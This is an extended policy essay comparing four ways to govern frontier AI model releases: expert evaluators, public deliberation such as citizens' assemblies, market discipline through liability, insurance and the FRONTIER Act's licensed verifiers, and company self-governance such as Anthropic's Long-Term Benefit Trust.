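Professional reputation also gives experts a reason to be careful. If an institute clears a model and a university laboratory then shows that it helps people make nerve agents, others in the field will know that the institute missed the danger. The Frontier Model Forum reports that when outsiders repeat a developer's tests, they often find mistakes in how the developer ran or scored them, or results that change with small differences in wording. Scientists can earn credit by finding such errors in each other's work. But Hume thought people care most about the good opinion of their own group, so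 if most of an evaluator's peers work for frontier developers, professional honour may encourage leniency.

Experts can also take a longer view than politicians, if politicians can't easily punish them for it. An official with a secure ten-year appointment can worry about a danger that will take eight years to appear. Madison made a similar argument for giving judges permanent tenure.

The existing bodies have little of this protection. CAISI has had three names under two administrations. NIST lists its duties as including guarding American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. It therefore has to promote the industry abroad while testing its products at home. The new bills wouldn't necessarily change much. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the third of the proposals before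 Congress, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who makes the rules and licenses private verifiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). A legislature that wanted independent experts would have to give them secure posts and budgets.

### What has to be true of the experts

Competence here depends on a science of measurement that is still immature. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on measuring uplift, the help a model gives beyond what its user already knows. NIST published the draft only on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. The Frontier Model Forum warned in 2025 that the lack of technical standards made assessors' results hard to compare. It also noted that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make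 a weapon. Khan finds no agreed methods for assessing recursive self-improvement or loss of control.

Present tests still have some value. DualChem can show which of two models answers the same 600 questions more accurately. It is much harder to say which score makes a model too dangerous to release.

The experts also have to agree enough to act. Suppose two of five evaluators think the odd runs show a real danger, two think they were flukes, and one wants more data. An agency that requires proof of safety would refuse a licence, but under OpenAI's blueprint the company could launch.

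Finally, evaluators' professional pride has to outweigh their dependence on the developer. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may get less time with the developer's next model, or may be writing about a future employer. The blueprint would remove part of this pressure, since a developer could no longer avoid CAISI's evaluation by withholding its model. This is an advantage over the voluntary agreements. But CAISI would still rely on developers for data and methods, and probably for recruits.

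### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Suppose all of these assumptions hold, and the experts agree that releasing a model would speed up cancer research but raise the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Whether to release it still depends on how to compare the lives at stake, and on whether people who would gain nothing from the model should have to bear its risks. Virology can't answer these questions, so a virologist's opinion on them deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

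The usual reply is that experts should report the risks and elected bodies should set the limits. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that government has to "make the policy decisions", with companies like Scale supplying the tests. OpenAI similarly wants CAISI to inform policymakers. But its blueprint sets no limit on acceptable risk and leaves each release decision to the developer. Unless Congress set a limit, the company would decide whether 2 in 10,000 was acceptable. This fits badly with OpenAI's view that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation.

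Other proposals take the decision away from the company without giving it to elected representatives. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* praises a House bill under which CAISI would define "acceptable" risk with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. Experts and officials would then make much of the value judgement.

The division of work is also hard to maintain. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want stronger evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they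 can report probabilities and let others decide what to do.

Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities would improve many safety reports. "We think there is a 70% chance that the unusual test runs show a real danger" is more useful to a minister than "the model passed". But Rudner had anticipated this reply, and pointed out that a scientist who reports 70% has still decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Evaluators also have to choose whether to test beginners or biology graduates, and whether to give them an afternoon or a month, and these choices can greatly change the result.

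Legislators could make the division work better by setting limits that evaluators can test. For example, a law might forbid the release of any model that raises beginners' success rate at a specified laboratory task from 5% to more than 10%. Evaluators would publish a range of estimates and show how the result changed when they tested graduates instead. Legislators can only set such limits for dangers that somebody has already thought of and knows how to measure. Several parts of OpenAI's blueprint depend on the term "severe risk", which it does not define. If Congress also left the term undefined, evaluators and developers would have to decide what it meant.

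## Democratic input: the reasonable public

Many people think that those who would suffer if AI went wrong should decide how much risk is acceptable. Proposals to involve the public in overseeing AI range from online surveys to acts of parliament, and their supporters call all of them democratic. The proposals differ most in whether anyone has to do what the public decides.

### From consultation to law

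In a consultation, a company or government asks people what they think and then decides for itself. For a citizens' assembly, organisers choose perhaps 100 people by lottery, who hear evidence, argue for several weekends and make recommendations. In a referendum, every eligible voter can vote on a proposal. In a representative democracy, elected representatives pass laws, and OpenAI's blueprint uses "democratic" mainly in this sense.

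| Method | Who takes part | Who must obey the result |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Volunteers or paid respondents | Nobody |
| Citizens' assembly | A group chosen by lottery | Usually nobody, though a government may promise a response |
| Referendum | All eligible voters | Often the government, but some referendums are advisory |
| Elected representatives | A few hundred legislators | Anyone the law covers |

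An assembly's influence depends on what happens to its recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but the government then dropped or weakened many of them.

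### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles a developer uses in training. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults representative of the country by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how the AI should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

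Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the two shares to get its score. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement that most of the smaller group disagreed with could not reach the cut-off, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

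Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested and did about equally well at language and maths. This suggests public input need not make a model worse, although the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about accessibility for disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But it did not repeat the exercise for the new constitution it published in January 2026. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution, with input from a few outside experts and the model itself.

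OpenAI also funded experiments in 2023, giving $100,000 each to ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines for chatbots, including on vaccines, that had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The grants produced prototypes, and OpenAI set up a team to develop them further.

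That work led to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked possible chatbot replies to 5 to 20 prompts. An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. An internal review adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

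These exercises were about how a chatbot should behave. A participant could object to a rude reply but had no say in whether the company released a model that sometimes helps people make pathogens.

### Larger and binding exercises

In the largest recent exercise, Landemore reports, Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Anthropic gathered the answers in one week, so reaching huge numbers of people is no longer the main difficulty.

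California consulted its residents about AI in 2026, and more than 2,700 people in a state of about 39 million took part in surveys and live discussions, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. The organisers planned to choose the discussion groups by lottery, but only from people who had already taken part and expressed interest, so someone who had never thought about AI could not be selected (Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you on AI*). Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, limiting AI's use of resources, and setting safety rules. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the recommendations will "help guide policy decisions", a phrase that commits the state to very little.

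Voters have had much more power over data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, and voters favoured limits in 40. Nine measures were non-binding, but voters also approved five complete bans. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Residents can judge these demands fairly well, because they know the land and pay the electricity bills. But a company that can't build in Grove City can train the same model somewhere else, and the vote has no effect on what that model can do.

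### The case for the public

If the model in the release example helps someone start an epidemic, the company's investors lose money and many other people may die. Those people had no chance to refuse the risk. Landemore argues that people are owed a say in "what they're being both protected from and disrupted for". This argument would hold even if citizens judged no better than experts. But it may require a larger public than any one country can assemble. A panel of Americans might accept a risk of epidemic in exchange for American jobs, while people in Kenya would share the risk without getting the jobs.

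Ordinary people chosen by lottery also have fewer reasons to please a developer. Claudia Chwalisz, who runs the democracy organisation DemNext, points out in Denizen's *Citizens' Assemblies* that members can't seek re-election, so they need no campaign money. Bribing them is risky too. Suppose a company wants to buy 51 votes in an assembly of 101, and each person it approaches has a 10% chance of reporting the offer. If they decide independently, the chance that all 51 stay quiet is about 0.5% (0.9⁵¹), compared with 90% for a single official. The protection is weaker if the company knows the vote is close. Switching three votes would turn a 53–48 majority for delay into a 51–50 majority against it, and the chance that all three people stay quiet is about 73%.

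This independence might also help rival developers slow down together. Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, compare them to hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Each would gain more from a shared slowdown than from a temporary lead, but needs to know the others are slowing down too. Evaluators engaged by the labs can't reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly independent of both labs and national governments.

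Supporters also argue that varied groups can judge well. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated teams of simple programs searching for the highest of many numbers arranged in a circle. Each program checked the numbers at its own fixed set of distances ahead, and continued from where a teammate had stopped. Teams of randomly chosen programs often beat teams of the best individual programs, because the best programs searched in similar ways and got stuck in the same places. Landemore built on this result in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013) to argue for including many people in political decisions.

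The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem Hong and Page published with the simulation was trivial and had no implications for real groups. The simulation also made teamwork easy, because every program could recognise a higher number when a teammate found one. A citizen who correctly suspects that the odd test runs are a real danger may have no such way to convince the other members.

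### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet gave a more general argument for large groups in 1785. Suppose 101 citizens vote on whether the odd runs show a real danger. Each has a 55% chance of being right, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, so its chance of being right is the sum of

C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k)

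for every k from 51 to 101, where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. The total is about 84%. With 1,001 citizens it is over 99.9%.

If each citizen is right only 45% of the time, the same calculation gives the majority about a 16% chance of being right, and adding more citizens lowers that chance further. The theorem therefore supports large groups only on questions that people get right more than half the time. It also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether the runs were flukes is such a question, but whether a cancer drug is worth a small risk of an epidemic may not be.

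Real citizens also influence each other. Suppose 21 of the 101 copy one persuasive speaker, who is right 55% of the time like everyone else. The majority's chance of being right drops from 84% to about 58%, because those 21 all vote the same way and usually outweigh the margin among the other 80. If 31 people copy the speaker, the assembly is barely more likely to be right than the speaker alone.

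A chatbot could have the same effect without anyone in the room noticing. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that AI can persuade people at scale and make their preferences more alike. If 31 members each ask the same model at home about the test results, they may arrive with nearly the same opinion.

Deliberative democrats can answer that shared information also makes people better judges. If good evidence raised each of 101 citizens' chance of being right from 55% to 60%, and their remaining mistakes were still independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. This requires sound evidence. If the tests missed a danger that appears after several days of work, all the citizens will have read the same reassuring results and could make the same mistake.

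### Ignorance and bias

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to study politics, because one vote almost never changes the result. This is now called rational ignorance. Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) went further, arguing that ignorant voters err in the same direction, for example by underestimating the benefits of foreign trade, so their mistakes don't cancel out as random ones largely would. Caplan also argued that voters hold on to comforting beliefs because an individual voter loses almost nothing by being wrong. In Condorcet's terms, each voter's chance of being right may be below 50% on some questions.

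Assemblies partly answer Downs. If the other 100 members are equally likely to vote either way, one member has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote. In a referendum with ten million other voters, the chance under the same assumption is about 1 in 4,000, and it is far smaller if the vote isn't close. Assembly members also get time to study and people to ask. Assemblies protect less against Caplan's biases, since a member can study for a month and look only for evidence that confirms a first impression.

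Elected representatives can hire advisers and study issues full time, but they answer to the voters Caplan worried about, who may give them little credit for preventing a disaster.

### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that legitimacy does not require wider participation, that it overlaps with existing institutions, and that it uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also thinks it creates moral blind spots and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

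For the release decision, this might mean requiring an agency to publish its criteria and explain each decision to an elected committee, without creating a new assembly. The objection that participation is demanding has some force, because people with spare weekends can take part more easily than people with two jobs. The objection that a new assembly would duplicate existing institutions is weaker while none of them has clear authority over releases. When the US government restricted models in 2026, members of Congress had to write letters to find out who had decided and how. That supports Himmelreich's remedy, but it also shows that existing institutions are far from providing it.

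In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally. They identify eight arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible but that they consider misconceptions. They accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

### Who sets the agenda

Whoever runs an exercise can influence the result without changing any votes. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, and 275 statements, including these, remained after moderation. Most of the reasons for removal were ordinary, such as duplication or nonsense. But the moderators also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution would not enable the model to do that, though participants may still have cared about it. OpenAI also chose the prompts its participants saw, and acknowledged that this shaped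 their feedback.

Landemore's own plan has this problem in its first stage. She wants AI companies to use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months and produce a draft global constitution for AI. She acknowledges that the participants might be unrepresentative and that the models are not neutral, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that found the values of 25 frontier models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. She would therefore add slower stages, in which people deliberate with each other online and then in national assemblies, before a global assembly ratifies, amends or replaces the draft. The United Nations would convene the global assembly so that the companies don't own the result. No court could enforce the constitution, and Landemore compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human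 Rights.

A narrower role would demand less of citizens. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes that assemblies set values and acceptable levels of risk in advance, and later review whether institutions respected them. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because this must be done quickly and sometimes requires secret information. In the release example, an assembly could decide in the spring that no model may raise the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic by more than 1 in 100,000, and evaluators would estimate the risk of each new model in the autumn. A company could still ignore the limit unless a legislature had made it law.

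## Market discipline: the self-interested but well-informed firm

The central idea of market discipline is that even a company that doesn't care about the public might respect a limit on risk if breaking the limit would cost it more than keeping it. In the release example, a chief executive who cares only about profit will still delay the launch if lawsuits, insurance premiums or lost customers would cost more than three months of sales.

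Liability assumes that a company is as self-interested as Hume's knave, and it also makes use of what the company knows. Under ordinary regulation, an official has to work out which precaution a company should take. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that liability leaves this choice to the company, which often understands its own risks and costs better. For example, a developer's engineers may know that removing a few thousand virology papers from the training data would prevent most of a model's dangerous answers for $2 million, while an inspector might never learn that this was possible.

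### What a bankrupt company can't pay

Suppose that launching the model carries a 1% chance of an epidemic that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a $5 billion precaution that would remove the risk is well worth buying. If the company is liable for all the harm and can pay for it, it will buy the precaution, because spending $5 billion saves it an expected $10 billion.

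But a company worth $200 billion can't lose more than $200 billion. Its expected liability is 0.01 × $200 billion, or $2 billion, and a self-interested company won't spend $5 billion to avoid that. Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Making the company liable only if it was negligent doesn't help, since it would still have to spend $5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2 billion.

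In this example, the company would have to be worth $500 billion before the precaution paid for itself. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth far more, but a large company can put a risky product in a subsidiary that owns very little. The harm could also be much larger. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, which no company could pay.

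### Punishing near misses

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a company causes a smaller harm, courts could also charge it for having risked a catastrophe it couldn't pay for. Suppose someone uses a company's AI model to make a pathogen that infects twelve people and then dies out. Ordinary damages might come to $50 million. Weil would add punitive damages to reflect the much worse outbreak the company had risked.

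In the example, the company already expects to pay $2 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm, which leaves $8 billion uncovered. If there is a 10% chance of a near miss, a court could set punitive damages at $80 billion, because 10% of $80 billion is $8 billion. The company can afford to pay that, so its expected liability rises to the full $10 billion. It then buys the precaution, assuming the precaution also prevents near misses.

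The scheme works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of a near miss were only 1%, the punitive damages would have to be $800 billion, but the company could again lose no more than $200 billion. Its total expected liability would be $4 billion, still less than the cost of the precaution. In this example, the chance of a near miss has to be at least 1.5% for the scheme to work.

A court would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been. If one expert says 1% and another says 0.1%, their figures for the damages will differ about tenfold. American law is another obstacle, since punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and $80 billion in punitive damages would be 1,600 times the ordinary damages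 of $50 million. A company that could lose $80 billion over twelve infections would also have a strong reason to hide them.

### Insurance

Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance. If the company had to insure against the whole $1 trillion, a fair premium would be about $10 billion, and an insurer that saw the company take the precaution could cut the premium to almost nothing. The insurer would then oversee the company with its own money at stake. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866 when boilers often exploded, is a good precedent because it inspected boilers before insuring them.

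Shavell showed that compulsory insurance improves safety if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but can reduce safety if they can't. In that case, a careless company pays the same premium as a careful one, and the insurer bears the loss. An insurer of AI models therefore needs to understand the strange test runs as well as any regulator does.

Insurers also have limited money. The combined capital of all American property and casualty insurers is roughly $1 trillion, and it has to cover hurricanes and car crashes as well. US nuclear operators must buy private cover and contribute to a shared fund, but together these provide only about $16 billion for an accident. If the law made the AI company buy $100 billion of cover, its own assets and the insurance would pay for up to $300 billion of harm, and the expected liability would rise only from $2 billion to $3 billion.

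In practice, many insurers have tried to avoid AI risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not the same AI failure at 10,000 companies at once.

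Others have begun to sell narrower cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, offered policies that pay if a chatbot performs much worse than it did at first, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, insures AI agents that have passed an audit against its own standard, much as the boiler company did. These insurers can measure the failures they cover and expect to see enough of them to set a price, whereas there is no record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate a premium.

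### Customers and competitors

Companies also lose money when customers stop trusting them. A bank won't renew its contract for an AI agent that deletes its records, so developers compete on reliability without anyone telling them to. This works best when the customer suffers the harm and can see who caused it. But a bank that uses the model for spreadsheets loses nothing when the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen, and the bank may prefer the company that launches first. Investors have more reason to worry, since a catastrophe could make their shares worthless, though at some companies, including Anthropic, most shareholders have little say.

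Competitors can have a reason to police each other if one company's accident would ruin them all. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and its ratings came to affect their insurance premiums. In his 1994 study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees found that it had improved safety, but that its influence depended partly on a public regulator that could act against plants that ignored the institute. AI developers may have a similar shared interest in avoiding a disaster, but they gain more from overtaking each other than power stations in different states do.

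### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for oversight. A government would set the outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcome.

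Suppose the government decides that a model must not raise beginners' success rate at a specified laboratory task above 10%. One private regulator might recruit 200 volunteers and test them in a laboratory. Another might monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is working on a pathogen. If the second method were just as accurate and took a week instead of three months, developers would switch to it, and the first regulator would have to improve.

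American bills call such a private regulator an independent verification organisation (IVO). It would check a developer's safety practices under a government licence. Hadfield argued in the Washington Examiner that the government can't simply pay CAISI to run the tests, because adequate tests don't exist yet. Hadfield expects investment and talent to flow into developing those tests if the law guarantees verifiers paying customers.

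*Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the first federal version from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, adds that private organisations are "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. But that version would raise CAISI's funding from $15 million to $100 million a year and let it pay technical experts more than usual government rates. Some of CAISI's slowness may therefore come from its budget. Private verifiers would also recruit from the same small group of experts as CAISI and the developers.

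### The two House bills

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, brought the idea to the U.S. House of Representatives in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft they released in June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours. In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The table compares how the two versions treat verifiers.

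| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need a verifier | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years |
| Who licenses verifiers | The director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Who hires the verifier | The developer | The developer |
| What the verifier can see | Unredacted records, staff and systems, under security rules | The same |
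| Whom it must warn of an imminent catastrophe | Federal and participating state attorneys general, within seven days | The Commerce Secretary, within 72 hours |
| Who could stop a model | Possibly a court, if an attorney general asked | The Commerce Secretary |

The June draft's revenue threshold comes from the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. The July bill also has a middle group of developers, with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years. They would not need a licensed verifier but would have to hire an auditor each year to check that they were following their own published safety frameworks.

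The June draft would let an attorney general seek an injunction "ensuring compliance" with the law, which would require a developer to hire a verifier, give it access, file reports and follow its own safety framework. Hadfield wrote that an attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous, but the draft would not expressly forbid launching one. Unless the Commerce Department used its power to write stricter rules, a developer that had filed every report and followed its framework could argue that the court had nothing to enforce. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, similarly concluded that the draft relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over releases.

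The July bill is clearer about emergencies. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's release or development if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. The Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce it, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The developer could challenge a final order in the same court.

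A verifier might also find a danger that was serious but not imminent. In the release example, the company could say that a beginner would need many months to use the model's advice. The verifier would report the problem and recommend corrections, and the company would have to publish a redacted version of the report and describe its response. But unless the Under Secretary's rules required the corrections, the company could apparently launch anyway.

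The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might therefore have to decide whether faster cancer research justifies a higher chance of an epidemic. That is a value judgement, and a private firm hired by the developer is no more entitled to make it than a virologist is.

### What the verifier stands to lose

Both versions would protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed. The only exception is for deliberate misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". This removes liability, the first tool of market discipline, from the firm that is supposed to supply the discipline. A practical reason for the protection is that a verifier worth $50 million could not pay for the damage from an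 epidemic anyway, and might refuse to assess dangerous models if a single mistake could bankrupt it.

The main threat to a careless verifier is therefore the loss of its licence. Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs and counts Hadfield as a colleague, praises the July bill for letting the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. The bill also improves on the June draft by letting a verifier keep its licence if it identified a flaw and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored, which gives verifiers a selfish reason to report problems.

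Verifiers also have a selfish reason to overlook problems, because developers choose which verifier to hire. If one verifier usually demands three months of extra work and another usually demands two weeks, a developer in a hurry will prefer the second. Choosing the evaluator likely to be most lenient is called evaluator shopping, and companies that pay their own auditors or credit-rating agencies have a similar opportunity. The July bill forbids any payment that depends on the result of the yearly compliance audits, but it leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the Under Secretary. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward, but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

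Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. That flexibility is valuable when tests go out of date within months, but it also means much of the bill's strictness would depend on whoever approved the verifiers' methods.

OpenAI also supports the measure, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A simple explanation is that the bill would replace many state rules with a single national standard. Stigler's theory gives a reason to be suspicious when an industry welcomes its own regulation, since large companies can use costly rules to keep out small ones. It doesn't fit well here, though, because the bill exempts smaller developers from the most expensive requirements.

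The bill is not yet law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In early September, the bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

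### Trusting the licensor

Market discipline requires little of people's motives beyond self-interest that matches the company's. An executive who will collect a bonus at launch and leave within a year may ignore the risk of a lawsuit five years away. Market discipline also requires a lot of information. The developer must recognise a danger before it can weigh the cost, and courts and insurers must be able to estimate that cost. They can do this fairly well for a faulty chatbot but hardly at all for an unprecedented epidemic.

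When private prices fail, regulatory markets rely on a public licensor to set the standard and punish bad verifiers. The licensor has to recognise poor verification, which may be nearly as hard as testing the models directly, and be willing to revoke a licence. If only three verifiers exist and one serves half the industry, revoking its licence would leave several developers without a verifier and bring many angry complaints to the Commerce Department.

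The July bill would rely on the Under Secretary's good motives, although supporters of market discipline hoped to avoid relying on those of any official. The Under Secretary would also owe the job to a Commerce Secretary whom developers could lobby. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, but could only recommend changes. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for issuing the first licence. Developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after that licence was issued, so an Under Secretary could spare them the requirement by approving no verifiers.

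## Company self-government: the mission-minded insider

Unlike market discipline, which is designed for executives who care only about profit, company self-government assumes that some people in the company care about the public, and it tries to give them enough power to act on that concern. In the release example, suppose the head of safety believes the odd test runs show a real danger. Whether the company then stops the launch depends on what it has promised, who sits on its board, and whether colleagues will support someone who objects.

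### Promises, teams and boards

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that names the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they will put in place before training or releasing a model with those capabilities. Anthropic published one of the first in September 2023. A company's head of safety can point to the framework as a promise, but the company can rewrite it.

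Internal safety teams run the tests and build the safeguards, with whatever staff and computing power management gives them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

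Other staff can refuse work, complain to directors or warn outsiders, though doing so can cost them money. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing staff that they would lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported them.

The board can overrule all of these people, because it hires and fires the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore each given a separate body power over who sits on the board.

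### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This status helps protect directors from investor lawsuits if they give up profit for safety, but it doesn't require them to give up any. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public can't sue just because they are at risk, for example from an engineered disease.

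The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to supply directors who take the purpose seriously. It holds one special share that has no financial value but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

Trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so they make no direct profit when a launch raises the share price. They do earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The company can also offer a trustee a job. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's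 chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no public sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but other trustees now know that such jobs exist.

Of the four current trustees, one runs a global health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one chaired the US Federal Reserve and one studies physics at Harvard. None of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. In the release example, the trustees could advise against the launch, but to prevent it they would probably need directors willing to overrule management.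 They would also have to hear about the odd runs in time.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. They use it to elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to Lichtenberg, if a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

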